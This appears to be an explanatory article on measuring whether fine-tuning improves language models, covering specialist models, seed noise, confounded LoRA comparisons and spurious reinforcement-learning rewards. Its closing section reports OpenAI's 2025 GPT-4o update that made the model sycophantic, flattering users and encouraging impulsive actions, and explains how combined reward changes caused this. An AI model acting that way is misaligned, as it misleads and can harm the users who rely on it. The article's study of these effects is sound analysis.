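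Ren and colleagues conclude that gains on exams do not carry over to real clinical work. Their own results are more mixed. Ten of the 13 medical models also beat their base models on the hospital records, including all nine built on Llama models, which improved by a wide margin. The HuatuoGPT-o1 recipe raised a Llama model's accuracy from 28.5% to 37.3%, but it raised a stronger Qwen model's accuracy only from 40.4% to 41.0%.

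The same medical model can also gain on some tests and lose on others. UltraMedical, which started from Llama 3.1, beat its base on both of Ren and colleagues' tests. But in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), it did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. None of these studies can show that a model is better at medicine in general.

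Continued pretraining can still help, as Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*. They trained three models further on 5.1 billion words of German medical text from the web. On German medical questions, the two models with about 7 billion weights gained 6.6 and 5.8 points over their own base models. A model with 24 billion weights gained only 1.6 points, about the size of the standard error on each of its two averages. The training also made the models worse at following instructions. Merging each model's weights with those of the original partly restored this ability, but the merged models tended to mix languages and write longer answers.

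### Law and finance

Mahadi and colleagues' study of Bangladeshi law is one of the most careful recent comparisons. They fine-tuned six small models on 1,728 examples, training each three times with different random seeds, and compared each with its base model. A model got credit for a question only if it chose the right answer in all four orderings of the options. The table gives the results on 150 new questions. The last column shows the base model's score when the prompt included five sections of law, one of which was relevant.

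| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Change in points | Base with the law in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7% | 44.9% | +16.2 | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.7% | 52.0% | +13.3 | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7% | 53.8% | +3.1 | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.3% | 60.0% | +2.7 | 76.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0% | 58.9% | −11.1 | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.7% | 69.1% | −7.6 | 94.0% |

Fine-tuning helped the two weakest models and harmed the two strongest. The changes for the two in the middle were too small to distinguish from chance. Putting the law in the prompt, without any training, raised the score by 15 to 19 points for every model but the weakest. The losses from fine-tuning were smaller when the law was also in the prompt, at 6.0 points for Gemma-4-E2B and 2.9 points for Qwen3.5-4B, and the 2.9-point loss could be chance. Fine-tuning did not detectably increase how much any model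 benefited from having the law in the prompt.

In finance, He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, asked models to find errors planted in 973 documents, most of them Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 score of 9.9%. Of two finance models built from it, Dianjin-R1-7B did better, at 15.8%, and Fin-R1 did worse, at 3.2%. Both developers had trained their models on financial material, so a buyer could not have told from the label "financial model" which one would be better at this task.

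Khaybullina found a much larger benefit on narrow tasks. When both the original and fine-tuned models were given a description of the output structure, the share of exact answers to questions about financial reports rose from 14.7% to 40.0% after fine-tuning. The share of correct calculator expressions rose from 48.0% to 82.7%. Training took 32 minutes on one graphics processor.

These gains are too large to come from formatting alone, but they probably overstate what the model learned about finance. On the report questions, the number of right answers rose from 11 to 30 out of only 75, and some of the questions came from the same company filings as the training examples. On one task with computer-generated examples, the score for matching the expected wording rose from 0% to 100%, which suggests that the model learned the generator's phrasing. Khaybullina also trained the model with only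 one seed.

### When adaptation helps

The clearest gains come from training a model on the same task it will be tested on. In a study by He and colleagues, training on related financial tasks, such as answering questions or classifying text, did not teach a model to find errors. Training Qwen3-14B on error-finding itself raised its F1 score by 10.7 points. Jeong and colleagues' results on clinical notes fit this pattern, since fine-tuning on the task helped the general models as much as the medical ones. This gives the hospital a reason to train on discharge letters paired with good summaries rather than on medical exam questions.

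Weak base models usually have more to gain, as the results for Bangladeshi law and German medicine suggest. *LegalOne* (2026) reports that its legal model with 1.7 billion weights easily beat the general Qwen3 model of the same size and roughly matched the one with 8 billion. *Tug of Watts* (2026) is one exception. It fine-tuned Qwen3 models of several sizes for medical questions, and the larger models gained most, with the 14-billion-weight model's average accuracy rising from 74.7% to 81.0%. The hospital can therefore expect less from fine-tuning a strong base model, but it would still have to test whether fine-tuning helps.

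The base model's original training data probably matters too. German medical text may have made up much less of that data for Doll and colleagues' models than PubMed articles did for the models Jeong and colleagues tested. That would explain why continued pretraining worked better in German, though neither study tested this directly.

Training only on specialist text can be a mistake. *LegalMidm* (2026), a study of Korean law, found that adding general text to the legal training data improved results on legal tasks. Adapting a model also doesn't have to damage its general abilities. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), two models fine-tuned on filtered, machine-written questions about German law scored roughly the same on general tests as before.

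### How general models compare

A specialist model can beat its base model and still be a worse choice than a general model. On the hospital records in Ren and colleagues' study, the best of the 13 small medical models scored 43.3%. Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size with no medical fine-tuning, scored 43.6%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 64.1%. General models took the top seven places in Warner and colleagues' ranking on tasks with checkable answers. The medical model Baichuan-M3 came eighth, although it was third on open-ended tasks, behind two versions of GPT-5. *LegalOne* left older legal models out of its comparison because they were far behind the leading general ones. Newer models have since overtaken all of these general models.

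Even among models that a hospital can run itself, a newer general model may help more than specialist training of an older one. In He and colleagues' test, Dianjin-R1-7B scored six points above its base model, while the newer general model Qwen3-8B scored 30 points above that base. Most of that difference came from letting Qwen3-8B reason at length before answering. With extended reasoning turned off, it scored 17.4%, barely more than Dianjin-R1-7B.

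New releases also shorten the useful life of a fine-tuned model. *ASDA* (2026), a paper on adapting models for finance without training them, notes that fine-tuned expertise is tied to one base model, so an organisation has to train again when it replaces that model. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), which presents a family of financial models, warns that adaptation may become harder as base models improve. If the hospital moves to a new base model, it should first test that model without fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning method that improved the old one may add nothing or make the new one worse.

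## How much does a score change when only chance changes?

Suppose the invented hospital trains one version of its model with the near-duplicate letters and one without them. Doctors then check each version's summaries of the same 300 letters, accepting 240 (80%) from the first version and 249 (83%) from the second. Removing the near-duplicates may have helped. But these 300 letters may suit the second version by chance, either version might write different summaries if run again, and either training run might have produced a different model with another seed.

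### Which questions are in the test

The hospital cares about all the letters it will ever summarise, and the 300 are only a sample of them. The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if the hospital drew another sample of the same size. When a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the formula is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 80% on 300 questions (p = 0.8, n = 300), the standard error is 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 75.5% to 84.5%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score.

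The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. A hospital learns less from five letters about one patient than from five letters about five patients. Miller tested Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Allowing for the shared passages gave a standard error of 1.34 points, three times the simple formula's result.

If the hospital had tested its two versions on separate sets of 300 letters, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.3² + 2.2²), or 3.2 points. A 3-point gap would then mean little. But both versions summarised the same letters, and a letter that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared difficulty:

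Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the two models succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose the hospital's second version does better than the first on 12 letters, worse on 3 and the same on the other 285. The differences, scored +1, −1 and 0, still average 3 points, but the standard error of that average falls to 1.3 points and the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 5.5. The hospital now has fair evidence, from the same 300 letters, that the second model is better on letters like these.

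Small tests remain a problem even with pairing. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a team needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference between two models. Verma (2026) recalls a 36-question test whose results changed order when the test grew to 500 questions, in *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on a small budget.

### How the model samples its answers

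A model usually picks at random among the likely next tokens, so its score can change even on the same questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights. They ran each model 20 times on each of three mathematics tests, changing only the seed for sampling answers.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on two competition tests, AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have 30 and 40 problems. One extra correct answer on AIME'24 raises the score by 3.3 points. Their paper calls the 5-to-15-point figures standard deviations, but a score based on 30 independent answers cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the largest figures are probably ranges. The averages became much steadier after ten runs, the minimum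 the paper recommends.

They also rechecked several published methods for improving a small DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning. The resulting AIME'24 scores fell within the range that the original model produced by chance. Gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better. Differences in hardware across five computing clusters also changed one model's AIME'24 score by up to 8 points.

A team can reduce this noise by having the model answer each question several times and averaging the results. If it collects K answers to each of n questions, the variance of the score is:

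(variance from question difficulty + variance from answer sampling / K) / n

Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. The variance from the choice of questions remains. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Averaging four answers per question instead of using one halves the total variance of the score, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

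In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimated how much two typical models' scores must differ to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. Without pairing or averaging, the difference had to be 11 points. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4.

How much a model's score varies by chance can depend on the test. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) evaluated Qwen3-8B three times without fine-tuning it. The standard deviation of its scores was 4.3 points on GPQA, a difficult 198-question test, but about 0.2 points for accuracy on the paper's own specialist task.

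Teams sometimes avoid sampling noise by making the model always choose its most likely next token. Miller advises against this unless the model will also be used that way, because it changes the behaviour being tested. A model that would normally get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time now always gets it right, and one that would get it right 40% of the time always gets it wrong. The score stops changing between runs, but it depends more heavily on which questions are in the test.

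### The seed of the training run

More letters and repeated answers can make the hospital more certain about the two models it has trained. That is enough to decide which one to install. But to learn whether removing duplicates helps, the hospital also needs to know how other training runs with the same two recipes would have turned out. A training seed can shift many answers at once, so Wang warns against treating its effects on different questions as independent.

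In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe discovering this late in a project. They work at Sophea AI, a company in Athens, and used LoRA to fine-tune open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek, which they succeeded in doing. A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its answer. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 traces was in Greek, even though the questions were. The released models reasoned in Greek about 98% of the time.

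Accuracy on Greek questions about mathematics, common sense and logic did not improve. Kirouane and Petrocheilos blamed their training data and built five more versions of it. Then they trained one recipe for Alibaba's Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed. They used the same test questions each time and always took the model's most likely next token, so the differences in score came from training.

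| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Every difference that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had attributed to better data or a better training schedule was smaller than that span, and they withdrew five conclusions. The seed hardly affected the behaviour they wanted to teach. All three models reasoned in Greek, with traces of 132 to 152 words.

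### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team trains each of two recipes n times, and scores from the same recipe have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted a 90% chance of detecting a true effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For that, the effect Δ must be at least 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

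n ≥ 2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)²

With a standard deviation (σ) of 4.4 points, the team needs 11 runs per recipe to detect an effect of 6.3 points (10.2, rounded up) and 40 runs to detect an effect of 3.2 points (39.7, rounded up). Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not do either number of runs, and a study that compares many choices needs that many for every recipe.

These numbers are very uncertain because the 4.4 comes from only three runs. The 95% interval around it runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take three runs per recipe at the lower end and 406 at the upper end. The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Two of the scores are near 76 and one is 68.7, so the recipe may instead work normally most of the time and occasionally fail.

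*AQLoRA* (2026) shows how unreliable three runs can be. After three runs each on a small model, one fine-tuning method appeared far less stable than another, with 71 times the variance. One more run of each reduced the ratio to 1.9.

### What the other Greek controls showed

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also selected training examples by how well each trace showed a model trying ideas and checking them, but the selection had no visible benefit. A model trained on the best 15,607 examples scored 69.5, compared with 69.0 for one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples and 69.5 for one trained on all 62,562.

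The paper concludes that selection does nothing, but these results cannot establish that. The team had predicted a gain of more than 2 points. By the team's own formula, detecting a 2-point gain would take 102 runs per recipe, and the comparison appears to use only one.

In one comparison, all 12 fine-tuned models seemed to have become worse at common-sense questions, by 3.0 points. As a second control, Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave the models 300 of the questions again and asked for only the letter of the answer. The loss became a gain of 1.7 points, which is small enough to be chance on 300 questions. The original format had caused the apparent loss, and more seeds would not have exposed the mistake because the same format affected every run.

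Repeating the runs would not have revealed other errors either. An early scoring program read the last option a model mentioned instead of its stated answer, which gave fine-tuning a false advantage of 29.8 points. In the original logic test, 175 of 450 questions shared a 13-word sequence with the training data. The AI model that wrote the mathematics traces for training had also translated some of the mathematics questions. The base model scored 4.9 points lower on these questions than on those translated by people, while the fine-tuned models scored slightly higher on them.

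One effect on accuracy did hold across many runs. Six Qwen models trained only on reasoning examples, while nine went through a second phase that added about 59,000 ordinary question-and-answer and conversation examples. The reasoning-only models averaged 73.6 and the two-phase models averaged 66.7, a difference of 6.9 points. If the second phase made no difference, every division of the 15 scores into groups of six and nine would be equally likely. Only about four of the 5,005 possible divisions give a gap this large (p = 0.0008).

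But these runs were left over from the project rather than planned as an experiment, and their training data also differed. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared only runs with the same version of the data, too few remained to be conclusive (p = 0.125). The second phase also made models omit the requested final line more often, which accounts for part of the gap. OpenAI's model scored higher with two phases (68.1) than with reasoning only (62.5), in one run of each.

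The paper may also attribute too much to chance. It says that accuracy hardly changed, yet all four supervised fine-tuned models that the team released scored below their base models in mathematics, common sense and logic. Unlucky seeds are a poor explanation for lower scores in all twelve comparisons. Formatting explains some of them. Among answers with the requested final line, the Qwen model trailed its base by only 0.2 points in mathematics, but by 4.0 in common sense and 3.2 in logic.

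The team's final experiment used reinforcement learning to correct the formatting. The share of answers without the requested line fell from 24.1% to between 2.5% and 5.6% under three versions of the reward. A control model trained with random rewards still omitted the line in 22.1% of answers, so extra training alone did not cause the improvement. Accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points, but the team did not count this as a gain because it was within the range that different random seeds had produced.

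### Training noise in other models

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found large differences in score between runs that varied only in their random seed, especially on small datasets. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), Zhou, Savova and Wang fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of scores across seeds was 0.07 points on one task and 18.2 on another. Scores tended to vary more on tasks with smaller training sets, but the relationship was weak.

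Measurements on newer models also vary widely. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, and *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a tiny model to write database queries. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compared LoRA with ART, a method that trains an image to put in the model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. The table shows their results beside those of *AQLoRA* and the Greek team. Each figure comes from three training runs.

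| Source | Model and method | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| *AQLoRA* | Qwen2.5-7B, two forms of LoRA | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* | Qwen2.5-7B, medical answers | About 0.4 |
| *How Small Can You Go?* | 60 million weights, full fine-tuning | 0.8 |
| *How Small Can You Go?* | The same model, LoRA with rank 2 | 6.3 |
| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* | Qwen3.5-0.8B, LoRA, four tests | 0.9 to 1.6 |
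| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* | The same model, ART, one tool-use test | 7.4 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Qwen3.6-35B, LoRA | 4.4 |

The Greek result is therefore at the high end but not unique. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that their models' design may have amplified the noise. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so a different seed may change which sub-networks learn. The researchers did not test a model without this design. The table also shows that noise measured for one method may not apply to another, even with the same model and test. Safety scores also vary. Fraser and colleagues found that one recipe's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

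Fixing the seed does not always make training repeatable. *AQLoRA* found that, on a smaller model, three runs with the same seed varied as much as six with different seeds, because the software did not force the graphics processor to repeat its calculations exactly.

This kind of noise can look like a real effect. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) trained a model on four amounts of data with one seed, and its error rate appeared to fall steadily from 4.9% to 3.5% as the data grew. The team repeated all four sizes with three new seeds, and the average error rates were almost identical, between 3.97% and 4.07%.

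In other cases the effect is real but its size is uncertain. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a change to a reinforcement-learning method on Qwen3-4B. On AIME'24, the change raised the score by 1.15 points with one seed and 7.92 with another. Reinforcement learning can also give more consistent results. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a model to find items on a computer screen, three runs stayed within 0.9 points of each other on all three tests.

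Individual answers can also change while the overall score stays stable. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points across seeds. Yet two models trained with different seeds gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. At that rate, a hospital that retrained its model with a new seed could get the same score on 300 letters but a different result on about 16 of them.

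### When a single run is enough

By the Greek team's formula, one run per recipe (n = 1) can reliably detect an effect only if it is at least about 4.6 times σ. If σ is 0.4 points, as in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, the effect must be at least 1.8 points. With the Greek team's σ of 4.4 points, it must be about 20 points. Khaybullina's gain of 25 points on questions about financial reports, from a single seed, is larger than both thresholds.

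In *PRISM* (2026), a method for training a model to organise teams of AI agents beat supervised fine-tuning by 3.18 points on the average of several benchmarks. This gap is much larger than the noise, since the average had a standard deviation of at most 0.20 points across three runs of each method. A single run of each would almost certainly have given the same ranking. On one benchmark, however, the standard deviation reached 1.94 points, so a 3-point difference there could easily have been chance.

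Detecting smaller or noisier effects takes more runs. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to recognise unsafe prompts, using 15 seeds each for LoRA and full fine-tuning. In one comparison, with learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 2.75 points higher on average. Only three of the 15 LoRA runs scored at least as high as the worst full fine-tuning run, but an unlucky choice of seeds could still have hidden most of the difference.

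The hospital has to add training noise to the uncertainty from its 300 letters. Without training noise, its 3-point difference had a standard error of 1.3 points. If σ is 0.4, the combined standard error is √(1.3² + 2 × 0.4²), or 1.4 points, and the 95% interval still excludes zero. If σ is 1, the standard error rises to 1.9 points and the interval includes zero. With σ still at 1, testing on 3,000 letters would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points, so a 3-point difference would only just exclude zero. More letters would hardly help after that, because the seeds alone contribute 1.4 points.

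To find out which case applies, the hospital has to train the same recipe several times. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, and the true value could be more than six times as large. With ten runs, the upper limit falls to 1.8 times the estimate. Each run should also repeat the whole recipe. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2% for three seeds, but all three started from the same partly trained model and repeated only the last stage. Those scores would not show differences from the earlier stages.

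## Why is it hard to say which step caused a gain?

Even if the hospital trained with each recipe enough times, and tested the results on enough letters, that chance no longer affected the averages, it could still struggle to say how much each change contributed. The effect of one change can depend on whether the team has also made another.

### Two changes and four recipes

The hospital's team cleans its training data and raises the learning rate. The table gives invented average scores for all four combinations.

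| | Old learning rate | New learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 70 | 73 |
| Cleaned data | 72 | 80 |

Together, the two changes add 10 points (70 to 80). Cleaning adds 2 points if the team does it first (70 to 72) and 7 points if the team has already changed the learning rate (73 to 80). The new learning rate adds 3 points on the original data and 8 on the cleaned data. The separate gains of 2 and 3 points account for half of the 10. The other 5 appear only when the team makes both changes, an effect called an interaction. This could happen if, for example, a higher learning rate makes the model learn faster from good summaries but also from the mistakes in uncleaned ones.

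Ablations often start from the finished recipe and remove one part at a time. Here, going back to the original data lowers the score by 7 points and going back to the old learning rate lowers it by 8, so the two parts seem to contribute 15 points to a gain of 10. Ablations can also hide a contribution. If each change alone raised the score from 70 to 76, and both together also gave 76, removing either one would leave the score at 76, and a reader of the ablation table might conclude that neither change mattered.

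One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. It averages what each change adds over every order in which the team could make the changes:

Cleaning: (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5 points

Learning rate: (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5 points

These values add up to exactly 10. With two changes, each change's value is the points it adds alone plus half of the interaction. The equal split is a rule for sharing credit fairly and doesn't correspond to anything in the model. No comparison in the table shows a 4.5-point gain from cleaning, and the hospital should not expect 4.5 points the next time it cleans a dataset. The values also depend on which changes the team lists, so adding a third, such as a new instruction in the prompt, could alter both values even though the four scores above stay the same. With ten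 changes, the exact calculation needs scores for 1,024 recipes.

The four scores are more useful than the Shapley values for making a decision. If cleaning takes a month of doctors' time, the hospital needs to know whether cleaning will add 2 points or 7, which depends on the learning rate it will use.

Noise makes interactions especially hard to measure. The interaction here is 80 − 73 − 72 + 70 = 5 points. Because it combines four scores, its standard error is 2σ when the team trains each recipe once, compared with 1.4σ for the difference between two recipes. With the Greek team's σ of 4.4 points, the standard error would be 8.8 points, and an interaction of 5 points would be indistinguishable from noise.

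### When a new method gets better settings

Researchers have published dozens of modified versions of LoRA, often reporting that their version beats the original. But a method that works best at a low learning rate will look better than plain LoRA if researchers test both at a low rate. This is confounding, because the difference they credit to the method comes partly from the learning rate.

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA methods and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. Only one paper considered the learning rate, batch size and rank together. The researchers then compared plain LoRA with nine newer versions on four models: Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. They tried up to 16 learning rates, from about 0.000001 to 0.006. For some combinations of model and task, they also varied the batch size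 from 16 to 512 and the rank from 4 to 256.

PiSSA, one of the newer versions of LoRA, starts its two thin matrices from the dominant patterns in the original weights, while plain LoRA starts them from zeros and random numbers. The table shows both methods' scores on mathematics problems with Gemma-3-1B and a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
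| 0.000063 | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

Testing only at a learning rate of 0.00002 would show PiSSA gaining 4.6 points, while testing only at 0.0011 would show it losing 4.3. When each method uses its best learning rate, the difference is 0.2 points. Each score is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation below 1 point, so differences between random seeds do not explain the reversal.

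In Lee and colleagues' search on Gemma-3-1B, DoRA's best score was 21.0% and plain LoRA's was 20.5%. The thyroid surgery team in China compared the same two methods at a single learning rate, 0.00002. Its models and task were different, so that rate may have suited them, but a comparison at one rate cannot show which method is better when each has good settings.

The other results were similar. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. On the three larger models, where the team compared plain LoRA with four newer versions, the gaps ranged from 0.43 to 1.81 points. The order of the methods also changed with the rank. PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 or below and led by 0.33 at rank 256.

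Lee and colleagues attribute the methods' need for different learning rates to curvature, which is how sharply the slope of the model's error changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots. PiSSA's starting point has about ten times the curvature of LoRA's, and on Qwen3-0.6B PiSSA needed a learning rate about ten times lower.

In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 20 versions of LoRA by training Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics examples at eight learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001. At the lowest rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.1% and plain LoRA scored 52.8%. With each method at its best rate, the top version, LoRA+, scored 75.59% and plain LoRA scored 75.51%, a difference of about one question on a test of 1,319. The team used one fixed seed, so these results can't rank the top methods, but they show that LoRA-GA's 11-point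 lead over plain LoRA disappeared when the learning rate changed.

The same study also tested dropout, a setting that makes training ignore a random part of the input at each step. Dropout hardly affected most methods, but it reduced LoRA-GA's score from 72.0% to 51.3%. A team that copied its dropout setting from an ordinary LoRA recipe could have wrongly rejected LoRA-GA.

Some newer methods may still be useful. Lee and colleagues tested models of at most 13 billion weights, and they note that the developers of another version, LoRA-One, reported an advantage of about 2 points after trying many learning rates. Some versions may also preserve more of the base model's knowledge. But the hospital has little reason to choose a newer method before it has tuned plain LoRA properly. Some newer methods also need more graphics memory; DoRA needed 75% more in He, Ye and colleagues' measurements.

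### When random rewards raise the score

When researchers use reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics, a program usually grades the answers, giving a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the program with other rules, including a coin toss that did not depend on the answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that scored 49.4% on a test called MATH-500 before training.

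| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 points |
| The answer the original model gave most often | +27.1 points |
| Particular wrong answers | +24.1 points |
| Chance | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 points |

A team that tested a new reward only on this model could have seen a 20-point gain and credited the reward's design, even if the reward carried no information. On Llama and OLMo models, random rewards did little or lowered scores. Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods that need few or no correct answers for training. Both improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others.

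Part of the gain may come from measuring the starting model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than official or standardised tests did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher before training without the official chat template, the standard text that surrounds each question. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model up to that level.

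Shao and colleagues looked for a change in the model's behaviour that could explain the rest. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with at most 35.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. The team then made the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, without changing the weights. This raised its accuracy by 15 points, so the model could achieve much of the gain without training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of one Llama model by 21.6 points.

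It is less clear how random rewards could strengthen a model's existing habits. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a rule that limits how much training can raise a token's probability in one round of updates. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards could therefore favour what the model already tends to do. When the researchers turned clipping off, the steady gains disappeared, although some runs still improved by chance. In the February 2026 revision of the paper, they made clipping their main explanation and wrote that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect genuine improvements in ability.

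Wu and colleagues blamed contamination. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. Qwen's figure was zero on a newer test that it is unlikely to have seen in training. On new arithmetic problems generated by the team's program, correct rewards gave steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) later reported the same contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B but no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo.

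Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disputed both accounts. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it. Random rewards also helped a Llama model that had learned from the answers of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before training collapsed. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that strong models benefit because they give fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer errors. However, the Llama result is weak evidence against contamination because, as they acknowledge, the models it came from also show signs of having seen MATH-500.

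The most informative experiment is in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (September 2026). Mao, Yu and colleagues took two versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training. The later version had been trained on 5 billion more tokens, from a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text. The researchers trained both versions on identical answers with identical random rewards, and repeated this 16 times. The earlier version wrote the answers in one condition, and the later version wrote them in the other.

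| Who wrote the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Later version | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for the difference between the two columns, because both versions learned from the same number of accidentally rewarded wrong answers. Contamination is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the test used newly generated problems. Individual runs varied widely. When the later version learned from the earlier one's answers, the average gain was 4.5 points, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Wu and colleagues' finding that random rewards give no reliable gain is compatible with a few runs improving this much.

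Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one of 32 runs raised a model's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The training prompts contained no mathematics problems, so it would be a mistake to credit the gain to good training questions, just as it would be to credit the reward.

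Researchers still don't agree on why spurious rewards help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle. Llama almost never writes code when it reasons, so a habit of reasoning in Python cannot explain every case. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the research, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

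A hospital that uses reinforcement learning can test whether its grader caused a gain, even while the dispute is unsettled. It can train a control model with random rewards, as the Greek team did when it corrected its models' formatting. If the control improves as much as the main model, the grader did not cause the gain.

### When separate improvements do harm together

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

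OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The company often tests many small training adjustments separately, then combines them in one model and evaluates that. Each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

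Testing two changes separately can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 4 points above a flattering one, and each change gives the flattering answer 3 extra points. The honest answer still scores 1 point higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores 2 points higher and training starts to favour it.

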